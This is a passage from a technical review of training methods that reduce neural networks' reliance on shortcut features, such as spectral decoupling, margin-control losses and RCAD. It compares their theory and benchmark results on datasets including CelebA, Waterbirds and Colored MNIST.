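The exceptions may also explain why confident mistakes can be useful during training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues) finds that large learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts, and links this to confident errors on examples that break the shortcut. A logit penalty doesn't weaken the correction of these errors, because it pushes the logit in the same direction as the loss. When $m$ is −5 and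 $\lambda$ is 0.1, their combined force is 1.49.

### Strong features and weak ones

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that, for a linear model on centred data, spectral decoupling is the same as whitening the data and then applying ordinary weight decay. Whitening transforms data so that its features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

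Without whitening, weight decay favours features that vary a lot, because the model needs only a small weight on such a feature to change its output. The penalty for moving the output by a given amount is one twenty-fifth as large for a feature with a variance of 25 as for a feature with a variance of 1. Whitening makes the two penalties equal.

This works less well when the features are noisy. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a maximum-margin classifier learns from whitened data when there are many irrelevant features and the shortcut and the stable feature are equally noisy. If each feature's signal is +1 or −1 and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, then at a noise level of 0.1 the shortcut's weight, adjusted for scale, is about 2% of the stable feature's. At a noise level of 1 it is 59%, because the shortcut still improves predictions when the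 stable feature is unclear.

They then tested whitening on real data by retraining only the last layer of a network. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut is the presence of a negation such as "not". They explain that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and may sometimes be needed for the right answer. These experiments are indirect evidence about spectral decoupling, because they did not test it and its equivalence to whitening is exact only for linear models. They suggest that spectral decoupling should work best when the shortcut is also the strongest feature.

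### Coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues first tested spectral decoupling against a known shortcut on Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label for 90% of digits in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half and only 10% in the test data. A quarter of all labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

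| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Standard, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation aims to learn features whose link to the label is the same in several training sets, so each picture must be marked with the half of the training data it came from. Spectral decoupling did slightly better with the two halves mixed together.

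The penalised network did so while still using colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the trained networks on pictures with the digit removed and only the colour left. The standard and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, far below chance, so both nearly always followed the colour. Invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6%, as expected from a network that doesn't use colour.

The two colour-following networks differed in confidence. On these blank pictures, the entropy of their outputs was 0.00 after standard training and 0.41 with the penalty, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two classes. If the penalised network was equally confident on every picture, an entropy of 0.41 means a confidence of about 0.86, or a logit of about 1.8. The digit's shape can outweigh a logit of that size. In a network with an entropy near zero, the colour alone produces a logit too large for the shape to outweigh.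 When digit and colour appeared together, the penalised network scored 67.2% and the standard one 23.9%.

With the penalty, the network thus kept the shortcut but also learned a competing feature, as intended. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the network to someone learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. In their analogy, learning the arrows does no harm as long as the reader also learns to play chess.

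### Tuning on the answer

All the methods in the Colored MNIST comparison had their settings chosen using the test data. The *Gradient Starvation* project page calls this "cheating" and treats the results only as a probe of what the method can do.

This is a serious problem because of how the task is designed. Across the two halves of the training data, colour alone predicts the label 85% of the time and shape alone 75%, so when the two disagree, colour is the better guess. The network that scored 68.4% on the test data scored only 70.0% on the training data, so anyone choosing between models by their accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures would reject it in favour of one that relies on colour.

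Pezeshki and colleagues offer a possible way round this. Based on their search, they switched the penalty on at step 450 of training, which was also when ordinary overfitting began. One could find that moment without the test data, but they did not show that switching the penalty on when overfitting begins works on other tasks.

### Blond men again

On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Few test pictures show blond men, so this amounts to roughly 77 fewer errors on blond men and 590 more errors overall. Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, did better on both worst-group accuracy (87.8%) and average accuracy (91.8%), but it requires a gender label for every training picture.

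The version of the penalty in this experiment was more complicated than the one in the theory. It pulls the logits towards a target $\gamma$ instead of zero:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{y}-\gamma\|^2$$

Each class had its own $\lambda$ and target $\gamma$. The search gave $\lambda = 0.088$ and $\gamma = 0.44$ for the common class, and $\lambda = 0.012$ and $\gamma = 2.5$ for the rare class. Pezeshki and colleagues picked the values with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires gender labels for at least some pictures. Tuning therefore relied on knowledge of the shortcut, although training does not need it.

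Using separate penalty settings for each class also makes accuracy gains harder to interpret. Blond hair is rare in CelebA, so penalising blond pictures less can make the network predict "blond" more often, for women as well as men. This alone would raise accuracy on blond men, even if the network relied on gender as much as before.

### An independent comparison

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, give the figures needed to check this. They compared seven methods with standard training. On each dataset, they used the same network for every method and chose settings on validation data. Their main measure was the average of each group's accuracy, which is less strict than worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, they kept the class-specific targets from the original paper and tuned only $\lambda$.

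| Accuracy on CelebA | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 42.8% | 73.3% |
| Blond women | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 88.0% |
| Average of the groups | 80.3% | 88.6% |

Accuracy rose for blond people of both sexes and fell for everyone else. Shrestha and colleagues saw the same trade-off in other methods and took it as evidence that these methods had not learned the real signal.

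Log-odds give a rough measure of how much the use of gender changed. If a method only makes "blond" a more common answer, and scores are spread similarly within each group, the log-odds of a correct answer shift equally for men and women. Among blond people, the gap between women and men was 1.9 in log-odds after standard training and 2.3 after spectral decoupling. Among the rest, the gap in favour of men fell from 1.8 to 1.3, so the average gap hardly changed. Most of the improvement on blond men therefore looks like a general shift towards "blond", although these numbers come from a single training run.

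The other two datasets were harder. Biased MNIST has seven shortcuts at once, including the digit's colour, the background and the shapes around the digit. Each matches the digit in 70% of the training pictures but only at chance level in the test pictures. GQA-OOD consists of questions about photographs, and the score is the average of the accuracies on common and rare answers.

| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
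|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Group upweighting | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |

Only spectral decoupling and Learning from Failure train without shortcut labels. Learning from Failure trains a second network to rely on easy features and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. The other five methods use shortcut labels, and their scores on the last two datasets are averages over different choices of which shortcut to label.

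Spectral decoupling had the best score on CelebA and GQA-OOD, but it beat Group DRO on CelebA by only 0.1 points, and each method was run only once on each dataset. On Biased MNIST, where Shrestha and colleagues averaged three runs, it did slightly worse than standard training. The penalised network relied on the shortcuts about as much as the standard one. It was 31.2 points more accurate when the background colour matched the digit than when it didn't, the same gap as with standard training. For the texture colour, the gap grew from 25.5 points with standard training to 32.3 with the penalty.

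A likely reason is that learning more features helps only if the additional features are stable. A network that learns more than colour will learn the digit's shape on Colored MNIST, but it may learn another shortcut on Biased MNIST. Learning from Failure, which concentrates on the examples that easy features get wrong, gained 14.6 points on Biased MNIST.

### Medical images

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, applied the method to a more practical problem, finding cancer in prostate tissue slides. They trained networks on slides from a hospital in Helsinki, using either weight decay or the simple logit penalty, whose single setting they tuned on validation data. Across four test sets of increasing distance from the training data, the logit penalty raised accuracy by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 points,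 with the largest gain on slides from a hospital in the Netherlands.

This is the best evidence for the simple penalty, because the tuning did not use the test data. But it is less clear that a shortcut was involved. Much of the difference between the hospitals seems to come from how strongly the tissue was stained. Adjusting the Dutch slides to match the colours of the Finnish ones raised the accuracy of the weight-decay networks by 7.5 points, though they still did worse than the penalised networks. The penalty also improved results on artificially blurred slides by up to 12.4 points. These results show better tolerance of changes in image quality, which a network can gain without giving up any particular shortcut.

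Pohjonen and colleagues created a shortcut by adding small squares to 25% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, they added squares to all of the cancerous images and none of the healthy ones. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% with spectral decoupling. It was 87.5% for a control network whose training images all had squares, which made the squares useless as a cue.

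That gain of 8.5 points has the same weakness as the original results. The simple penalty did not help, so the gain came entirely from the version with four settings, which was tuned extensively on the test images. Small changes to those settings greatly reduced accuracy.

Their last experiment used a shortcut that arises naturally. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first with positive and negative cases from the same hospitals, then with a large number of additional negative cases, all from one hospital in Valencia. In the second case a network can do well in training by recognising where an X-ray came from. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On external data it fell by 0.065 with weight decay and by 0.067 with spectral decoupling, despite more than ten times as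 much training data. Pohjonen and colleagues concluded that the penalty had not prevented the shortcut. (They also report that spectral decoupling scored higher overall, but the order in which their text lists the scores implies the opposite.)

### Suppressing the stable feature too

A penalty strong enough to weaken a shortcut may also weaken the features that should replace it. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied this for penalties on weights in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, using linear models with three kinds of input: stable features already known to matter, stable features that nobody had identified, and shortcuts. The penalties mainly targeted the last two, which the model could not distinguish.

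A squared penalty on the weights provably never increases the shortcut's weight, but it also shrinks the weights of the unidentified stable features. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights can even increase reliance on the shortcut, because it favours solutions with few features and one shortcut may replace several stable ones.

In the synthetic experiments, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known features. When it was correlated with the unidentified features, only a penalty given accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect worked. On MultiNLI, penalties above a certain strength reduced the model's reliance on negation words but also made its predictions worse.

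Hong and colleagues did not test penalties on confidence, and the damage would probably take a different form. Linear regression with uncorrelated features shows why. With a squared weight penalty of strength 1, a feature with a variance of 25 keeps 96% of its weight, while one with a variance of 1 keeps 50%, so the penalty shrinks a weak stable feature more than a strong shortcut. An equally strong penalty on the squared outputs removes this bias towards strong features, but it halves the weights of both the stable feature and the shortcut.

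## Does training every example to the same level of confidence prevent shortcuts?

A penalty on logits pulls all training examples towards the same logit. Puli and colleagues argue that this equality weakens shortcuts, and that the explanation doesn't require gradient starvation. They prove this for a simple linear task, and losses based on the idea raised worst-group accuracy on photographs and online comments. But the proof assumes a stable feature that determines the label exactly, and later work shows that the shortcut can return when that feature is noisy.

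### A shortcut that adds no information

If the CelebA labels are correct, hair colour determines them, so gender adds no information when the hair is visible. A network could then bring its training loss to zero using hair alone, but standard training produces networks that use gender.

Puli and colleagues reproduced this puzzle in a linear task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input is

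$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta)$$

Here $z$ is the shortcut, which equals the label $y$ in a share $\rho$ of examples. The second entry is the stable feature, which always equals the label. The rest, $\delta$, is noise unrelated to the label. They set $B$ = 10, which makes the shortcut ten times as large as the stable feature. Each example had 300 entries, 298 of them noise. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and 10% of the test examples.

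An example's margin is the quantity $m$ from the account of gradient starvation, $m = y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's logit.

After 50,000 passes over the data, a linear model had a training loss of about $10^{-9}$ and a test accuracy below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of new examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% of those that broke it. It had used noise to fit the training examples that broke the shortcut. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so having too many weights cannot explain the failure. In a version with 800 inputs, weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50% at best, and stronger weight decay gave lower accuracy than no weight decay.

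### Why the largest margin favours the shortcut

Once a linear model gets every training example right, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further. As the weights grow, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so gradient descent keeps turning the weights in the direction that helps those examples. Earlier work proved that the direction converges to the one with the largest minimum margin for weights of a given length. Equivalently, one can fix the minimum margin at 1 and look for the shortest weights:

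$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^{\top}x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Take two examples with label +1, a shortcut of size 5 and a single noise feature. One example follows the shortcut, with inputs (5, 1, 0), and the other breaks it, with inputs (−5, 1, 10). The shortest weights are (5/27, 2/27, 5/27), which give these margins:

- follower: 0.926 + 0.074 = 1
- exception: −0.926 + 0.074 + 1.852 = 1

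The shortcut supplies 93% of the margin on a training example that follows it. On a training example that contradicts the shortcut, the example's own noise offsets the shortcut's effect. A new example that contradicts the shortcut but lacks that noise has a margin of −0.85, so the model gets it wrong.

The weights (0, 1, 0), which use only the stable feature, also give both examples a margin of 1, but they are 3.7 times as long as the weights that use the shortcut. When both solutions are scaled to a length of 5, the loss per example is about 0.00000001 for the shortcut solution and 0.0067 for the stable one. The shortcut solution can be shorter because a large feature needs only a small weight, and so does an exception's noise when there is a lot of it.

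The same thing happens with 298 noise features. Weights that copy one exception's noise raise its margin by about 298 but change any other example's margin by only about 17 in either direction. Puli and colleagues prove that if exceptions are rare enough, and $B$ and the number of inputs are both large enough, the largest-margin model depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature and is no more accurate than chance on new exceptions. The constants in the proof require more than five million inputs per training exception. The experiment had about three per exception, so it is separate evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes.

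### Equal margins

Now add a third example, a follower with the same noise as the exception, (5, 1, 10).

| Solution | Follower | Exception | Follower with noise | New exception, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 1 | 1 | 2.85 | −0.85 |
| Equal margins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the new example doesn't change the largest-margin weights, because they already give it a margin above 1. Requiring equal margins rules those weights out. The two followers differ only in noise, so the noise weight must be zero. The first follower and the exception then differ only in the shortcut, so the shortcut's weight must also be zero. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that, in their task, if there are more training examples than inputs, any linear model with the same positive margin on every training example uses only the stable feature.

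The number of examples matters, because on the first two alone, the solution that relied on the shortcut also had equal margins. The theorem doesn't cover large networks, which usually have many more weights than training examples and so can equalise the margins by memorising.

Lower confidence without equality achieves nothing: dividing the largest-margin weights by 2.85 leaves the new exception on the wrong side.

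Label smoothing, by contrast, does favour equal margins. With two classes and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, its loss is lowest when every example has a margin of 2.9 and rises beyond that, so its optimum in the linear task also uses only the stable feature. Focal loss has no such optimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Puli and colleagues did not compare their losses with label smoothing or focal loss.

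### Four losses

They call their own losses margin control. In the table, $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ is the usual loss and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. A negative slope means training raises the margin.

| Loss | Definition | Best margin | Slope at $m$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\ell(m)$ | none | −0.007 |
| σ-damp, $T$ = 2 | $\ell\bigl(m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))\bigr)$ | 2.56 | +0.04 |
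| σ-stitch, $u$ = 2 | $\ell(m)$ up to $u$, then $\ell(2u-m)$ | 2.00 | +0.73 |
| Marg-log, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | $\ell(m)+\lambda\log(1+m^2)$ | 2.65 | +0.03 |
| Spectral decoupling, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | $\ell(m)+\lambda m^2$ | 1.18 | +0.99 |

σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and the product peaks at $m = 1.278\,T$. σ-stitch reflects the loss curve at $u$, so overshooting costs as much as falling short by the same amount. The other two add a penalty that eventually outweighs the gain from more confidence.

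On the linear task, these losses brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it within 5,000 passes. They also brought a small neural network to 100% on a similar task, where standard training stayed below 50%. Spectral decoupling worked even though these data violate its original theory's assumption that training examples are almost orthogonal. Equal margins, rather than gradient starvation, explain that success.

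### Photographs and comments

The main experiments used CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. In CivilComments, the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

Puli and colleagues compared margin control with two methods that first look for the exceptions. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast first uses an ordinary network to guess which examples share a shortcut. It then trains a second network to represent examples of the same class similarly, whether or not they share the shortcut.

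The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell comes from tuning on validation data with group labels. The second comes from tuning without group labels, using accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
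| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The results without group labels are more impressive. Every margin-control loss beat every other method on all three datasets, whereas Just Train Twice fell below standard training on two of them. Margin control also took only about 20 minutes per pass over CelebA, the same as standard training, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

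The evidence that equal margins caused these gains is weaker. All three datasets have a rare class, so Puli and colleagues gave each class its own settings, and margins were meant to be equal only within a class. As with spectral decoupling on CelebA, such settings can raise worst-group accuracy just by making the model predict the rare class more often. Puli and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so readers can't check whether this happened. They also tried 96 combinations of settings for spectral decoupling on the photographs, but only 8 for standard training.

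Learning rate and weight decay also mattered a great deal. On CelebA, standard training exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations of these settings. Each margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, although its own settings were retuned for each combination using group labels. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate keeps margins from growing, as margin control does. Consistent with this, the best standard run had a loss of about 0.4 both on examples that followed the shortcut and on those that broke it. Barsbey and colleagues found the same benefit from large learning rates across several datasets and optimisers, but they attribute it to confident mistakes on the examples that break the shortcut.

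### Noisy features and wrong labels

A model can achieve equal margins only if the stable feature takes the same value in every example of a class, and real features vary. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear models on data that form clusters with some spread, where most examples lie in clusters that follow the shortcut. They prove that as the penalty on squared logits gets stronger, the decision boundary approaches that of squared-error regression, which still relies on the shortcut.

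In one version of the linear task, the shortcut is right in 90% of examples, and the stable feature varies around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Squared-error regression would ignore the shortcut if the stable feature didn't vary. With this variation, the stable feature contributes 0.5 to a typical logit and the shortcut contributes 0.4. The model then gets about 63% of the examples where the shortcut is wrong right, compared with 95% if it used only the stable feature.

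Lim and colleagues conclude that the largest-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcuts. Their proof covers only linear models, so it does not show how much of the gain on photographs would remain. The proof is consistent with the earlier theorem where the two overlap, since cluster sizes no longer affected the boundary when the clusters had very little spread.

Wrong labels cause a separate problem. If the errors are random and unrelated to the shortcut, the shortcut still adds no information, and a model with unlimited data could ignore it. In Colored MNIST, though, colour is correlated with the recorded label, including its errors, so the best predictor on the training distribution uses both colour and shape, with 1.6 times as much weight on colour. Lim and colleagues' result implies that a very strong squared penalty would raise that ratio to 2.1, so equalising margins cannot explain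 why spectral decoupling worked there.

Benchmarks made of real photographs also contain labelling errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* notes mislabelled birds in Waterbirds. Puli and colleagues trained a σ-damp model on a balanced subset of CelebA, where gender did not predict hair colour, and found blond people labelled "not blond" among its mistakes. That model's worst-group accuracy was 89%, which is a rough guide to what is attainable. Margin control reached at most 82.8% on the full data, so it tolerates some label noise.

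Label errors among the exceptions should do more harm, because a blond man labelled "not blond" becomes one more example that follows the shortcut. The *Optimal Transport Reweighting* experiments include such errors, with up to 60% of minority-group labels corrupted.

### Is memorisation what makes a shortcut harmful?

Removing the noise feature from the two-example problem changes the shortest weights to (0, 1), so the largest-margin model uses only the stable feature. The bias towards large margins did damage because the model could use the noise feature to memorise the exception.

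Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) focus on this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. In a similar linear task with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, standard training learned the shortcut first in every case. When the inputs had no noise of their own, the model then had to use the stable feature to fit the exceptions, and it classified new exceptions correctly. When the inputs had their own noise, the model memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for very large training sets and very weak weight decay.

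Real networks show signs of this too. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for a training picture depended on training on that picture, and found that it depended more for birds on the "wrong" background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of such examples to a small set of neurons.

Memorisation is not always harmful. In a regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues found that a little noise in the inputs let a model memorise the errors in the targets while still learning the true curve. With more input noise, the model learned the curve only partly, and with none, it distorted the whole curve to fit the errors.

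Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, requires larger margins on some examples than on others. Two helper networks each train on half the data and predict the other half. The main network then trains with the logarithm of those predictions (after a calibration step) added to its logits. If a helper gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the main network starts with a gradient of 0.05 on that example. If the helper gives it 0.05, the gradient is 0.95, and the main network's own margin has to be 5.9 higher than in the first case to reach the same loss.

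This method, which trains for higher confidence on likely exceptions to the shortcut, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on CelebA and 88.1% on Waterbirds without group labels. These results are well above those of any margin-control loss in the earlier study, though the size of the difference is uncertain because the two studies tuned their methods differently. Even so, they suggest that preventing shortcuts does not require equal confidence on every example.

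Memorisation isn't necessary for a network to rely on a shortcut, either. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network that gets fresh examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorise. The labels are all correct and depend on whether two inputs differ, which can't be determined from either input alone. A third input is the shortcut.

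When exceptions to the shortcut were rare enough, the network's accuracy approached 100% on examples that followed the shortcut and 0% on those that broke it, even after training on as much data as it would have needed to learn the true rule without the shortcut. Large margins on the majority, which followed the shortcut, slowed learning of the true rule. When exceptions made up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it never forgets the shortcut.

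## What does lowering confidence on artificially distorted inputs achieve?

The penalties described so far lower a model's confidence on its training examples. Another approach leaves the model confident on those examples and lowers its confidence on artificial inputs, made by distorting the examples until they no longer resemble real data. Setlur and colleagues proposed one such method, RCAD ("reducing confidence along adversarial directions"). It raised ordinary test accuracy on nearly every image benchmark they tried, usually by one to three percentage points. But their theory covers only chance correlations, and they did not test RCAD on data with a known shortcut.

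### How RCAD works

For each training input $x$, RCAD takes a large step in the direction that raises the loss. It then adds the entropy at the resulting point, $\tilde{x}$, to the usual training objective:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \alpha \nabla_x \log p_y(x)$$

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \lambda H\bigl(p(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The loss has the same form as the entropy penalty of Pereyra and colleagues, except that the entropy is computed on the distorted input instead of the original. On most datasets the step size $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the weight $\lambda$ was 0.02. The extra step increases training time by up to 30%.

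Adversarial training takes steps about ten times smaller than RCAD's and keeps the original label, so the network is trained to classify a slightly altered picture of a cat as a cat. RCAD changes the picture enough that it no longer looks like a cat, and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

Setlur and colleagues claim that adversarial directions consist largely of spurious features. If so, a large step in such a direction exaggerates those features, and penalising confidence on the result should make the network rely on them less. But in *With friends like these who needs adversaries*, Jetley, Lord and Torr found that image networks are easiest to attack in the same directions they use to classify. This is exactly true of a linear model, where the gradient points along the weights, so the step changes every feature in proportion to its weight, including the stable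 ones.

The gradient also contains the factor $1-p_y$. With the formula as written, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.99 in a two-class linear model with fixed weights makes the step 50 times shorter. An example that the model already fits well therefore hardly moves, and RCAD has almost the same effect on it as an ordinary entropy penalty. The theoretical analysis avoids this by using a different loss.

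### Why the step has to be large

The analysis uses a linear model with two classes, labelled $y$ = +1 and −1. One stable feature averages $\beta y$, and all the others are noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the label. Standard training still gives the noise some weight because of chance correlations. The length of the weight vector is fixed at 1.

The loss is $\max(0, \gamma - m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is its target. The gradient has a constant size while the margin is below $\gamma$ and is zero above it, so a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the margin of every example below the target by exactly $\alpha$. The analysis also replaces entropy with $e^{-|z|}$, where $z$ is the logit. Like entropy, this is highest at $z = 0$ and falls off on both sides.

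Suppose the step is just large enough to cancel the stable feature's usual contribution. The logits of the distorted examples are then centred on zero, and the noise spreads them out. The table gives the average of $e^{-|z|}$ for different amounts of spread, assuming the logits are normally distributed.

| Centre of the logits | No spread | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
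| 0 (after a large step) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 3 (after almost no step) | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.081 |

After a large step, average entropy is highest when noise adds no spread to the model's outputs, so rewarding entropy shrinks the weights on the noise. After a very small step, more noise brings some outputs closer to zero, which raises average entropy, so rewarding entropy makes those weights grow. Setlur and colleagues also argue against small steps because a barely distorted example still contains the stable feature, and the model can raise its entropy on that example by giving the feature less weight.

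They prove that training on this objective drives the noise weights below any chosen size $\varepsilon$, while the stable feature's weight approaches 1. The theorem requires a starting model that has already partly learned the stable feature. The step size must be at least comparable to both the margin target and the noise variance, and the gap between the classes must be at least comparable to the step size. The data required grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so making the noise weights ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples. This limits what the theorem can explain, because chance correlations do the most damage in small samples.

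### Does the toy experiment meet the theorem's conditions?

Setlur and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 20 training examples, setting $\beta$ = 0.5, $\gamma$ = 2 and the noise variance to 1. Standard training reached at most 70% test accuracy. Training that model further with RCAD and a step size of 0.7 removed nearly all the weight on the noise and raised test accuracy to 100%. With a step size of 0.01, the model relied on noise more than it did after standard training.

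These settings don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. A lemma that the proof depends on requires $\alpha \ge \gamma$, but here $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 2. The class gap $\beta$ is also smaller than both the step size and the noise variance. This alone might not make the theorem inapplicable, because it leaves some constants unspecified. The theorem also assumes that few training examples have margins below $\gamma$. In this experiment, even the ideal model, which uses only the stable feature, has margins of about 0.5, so essentially every example is below $\gamma$.

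The experiment is therefore evidence that RCAD can work outside the theorem's conditions, but it does not test the theorem. It still fits the explanation above, because in the ideal model a step of 0.7 moves a typical margin from 0.5 to −0.2, which is close to zero.

A second experiment used a small neural network and 20,000 examples. Two inputs determined the class, with each class forming a crescent. The other 623 inputs were pure noise, so the spurious features were again chance correlations. After standard training, the network classified every training example correctly but only 80.4% of new ones. RCAD raised this to 94.9%, while adversarial training with single-step attacks gave 78.8%. With 1,000 inputs instead of 625, RCAD still raised accuracy from 74.3% to 87.1%.

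### Accuracy on ordinary images

In the main tests, adding RCAD raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of four existing training methods and six image datasets. The methods were standard data augmentation, label smoothing, and two that cut out or blend parts of images. The next table compares RCAD with methods that train on altered images but keep the original labels. One of these, ME-ADA, looks for alterations that raise both the loss and the entropy. All figures are test accuracies (%) for a ResNet-18, averaged over ten runs.

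| Training data | Standard | Adversarial training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 images | 76.4 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

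The gains were largest when data were scarce. With 500 images from CIFAR-100, RCAD raised accuracy from 11.9% to 14.8%. We would expect this pattern if RCAD mainly removes chance correlations.

Label smoothing alone reached 77.4% accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, about the same as RCAD, for which Setlur and colleagues report 77.3% in one comparison and 77.7% in another. The two methods together reached 79.1%, so they seem to do partly different things.

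A larger network, Wide ResNet 28-10, gained less from RCAD in most tests. Its accuracy rose from 81.2% to 81.4% on all of CIFAR-100 and from 62.5% to 62.9% with 10,000 images, but it gained 2.1 points with 2,000 images. On ImageNet, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 and got 77.76% accuracy with RCAD and 77.45% without it. They call this result preliminary, partly because they did not tune RCAD's settings for ImageNet.

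On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, RCAD helped only when the step size was above 0.5, which is consistent with the theory. Replacing the entropy term with label smoothing on the same heavily distorted images worked about as well, and perhaps better on a few datasets. The size of the distortion therefore seems to matter more than the form of the penalty.

Setlur and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images. RCAD did consistently better than standard training, and its accuracy was about 25% higher on some corruptions, such as random noise and blur. But ME-ADA, which trains the network to keep the original label on altered images, did equally well overall, so these results don't show that lowering confidence on distorted inputs caused the improvement. As with the blurred tissue slides, testing on corrupted images also doesn't measure reliance on a shortcut.

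### Chance correlations and shortcuts as targets

In the theorem, RCAD removes features whose average is the same in both classes. A shortcut, such as gender in CelebA, has a different average in each class, so by this criterion it resembles the stable feature, even with more training data.

The objective can even be higher for a model that uses the shortcut. Suppose the stable feature and the shortcut both have a mean of +1 or −1, matching the label, but the stable feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the shortcut 0.1. If a step of size 1 moves every example, the average of $e^{-|z|}$ is 0.70 for a model using only the stable feature and 0.92 for one using only the shortcut. In this example, RCAD rewards the less noisy feature, whether or not it is stable.

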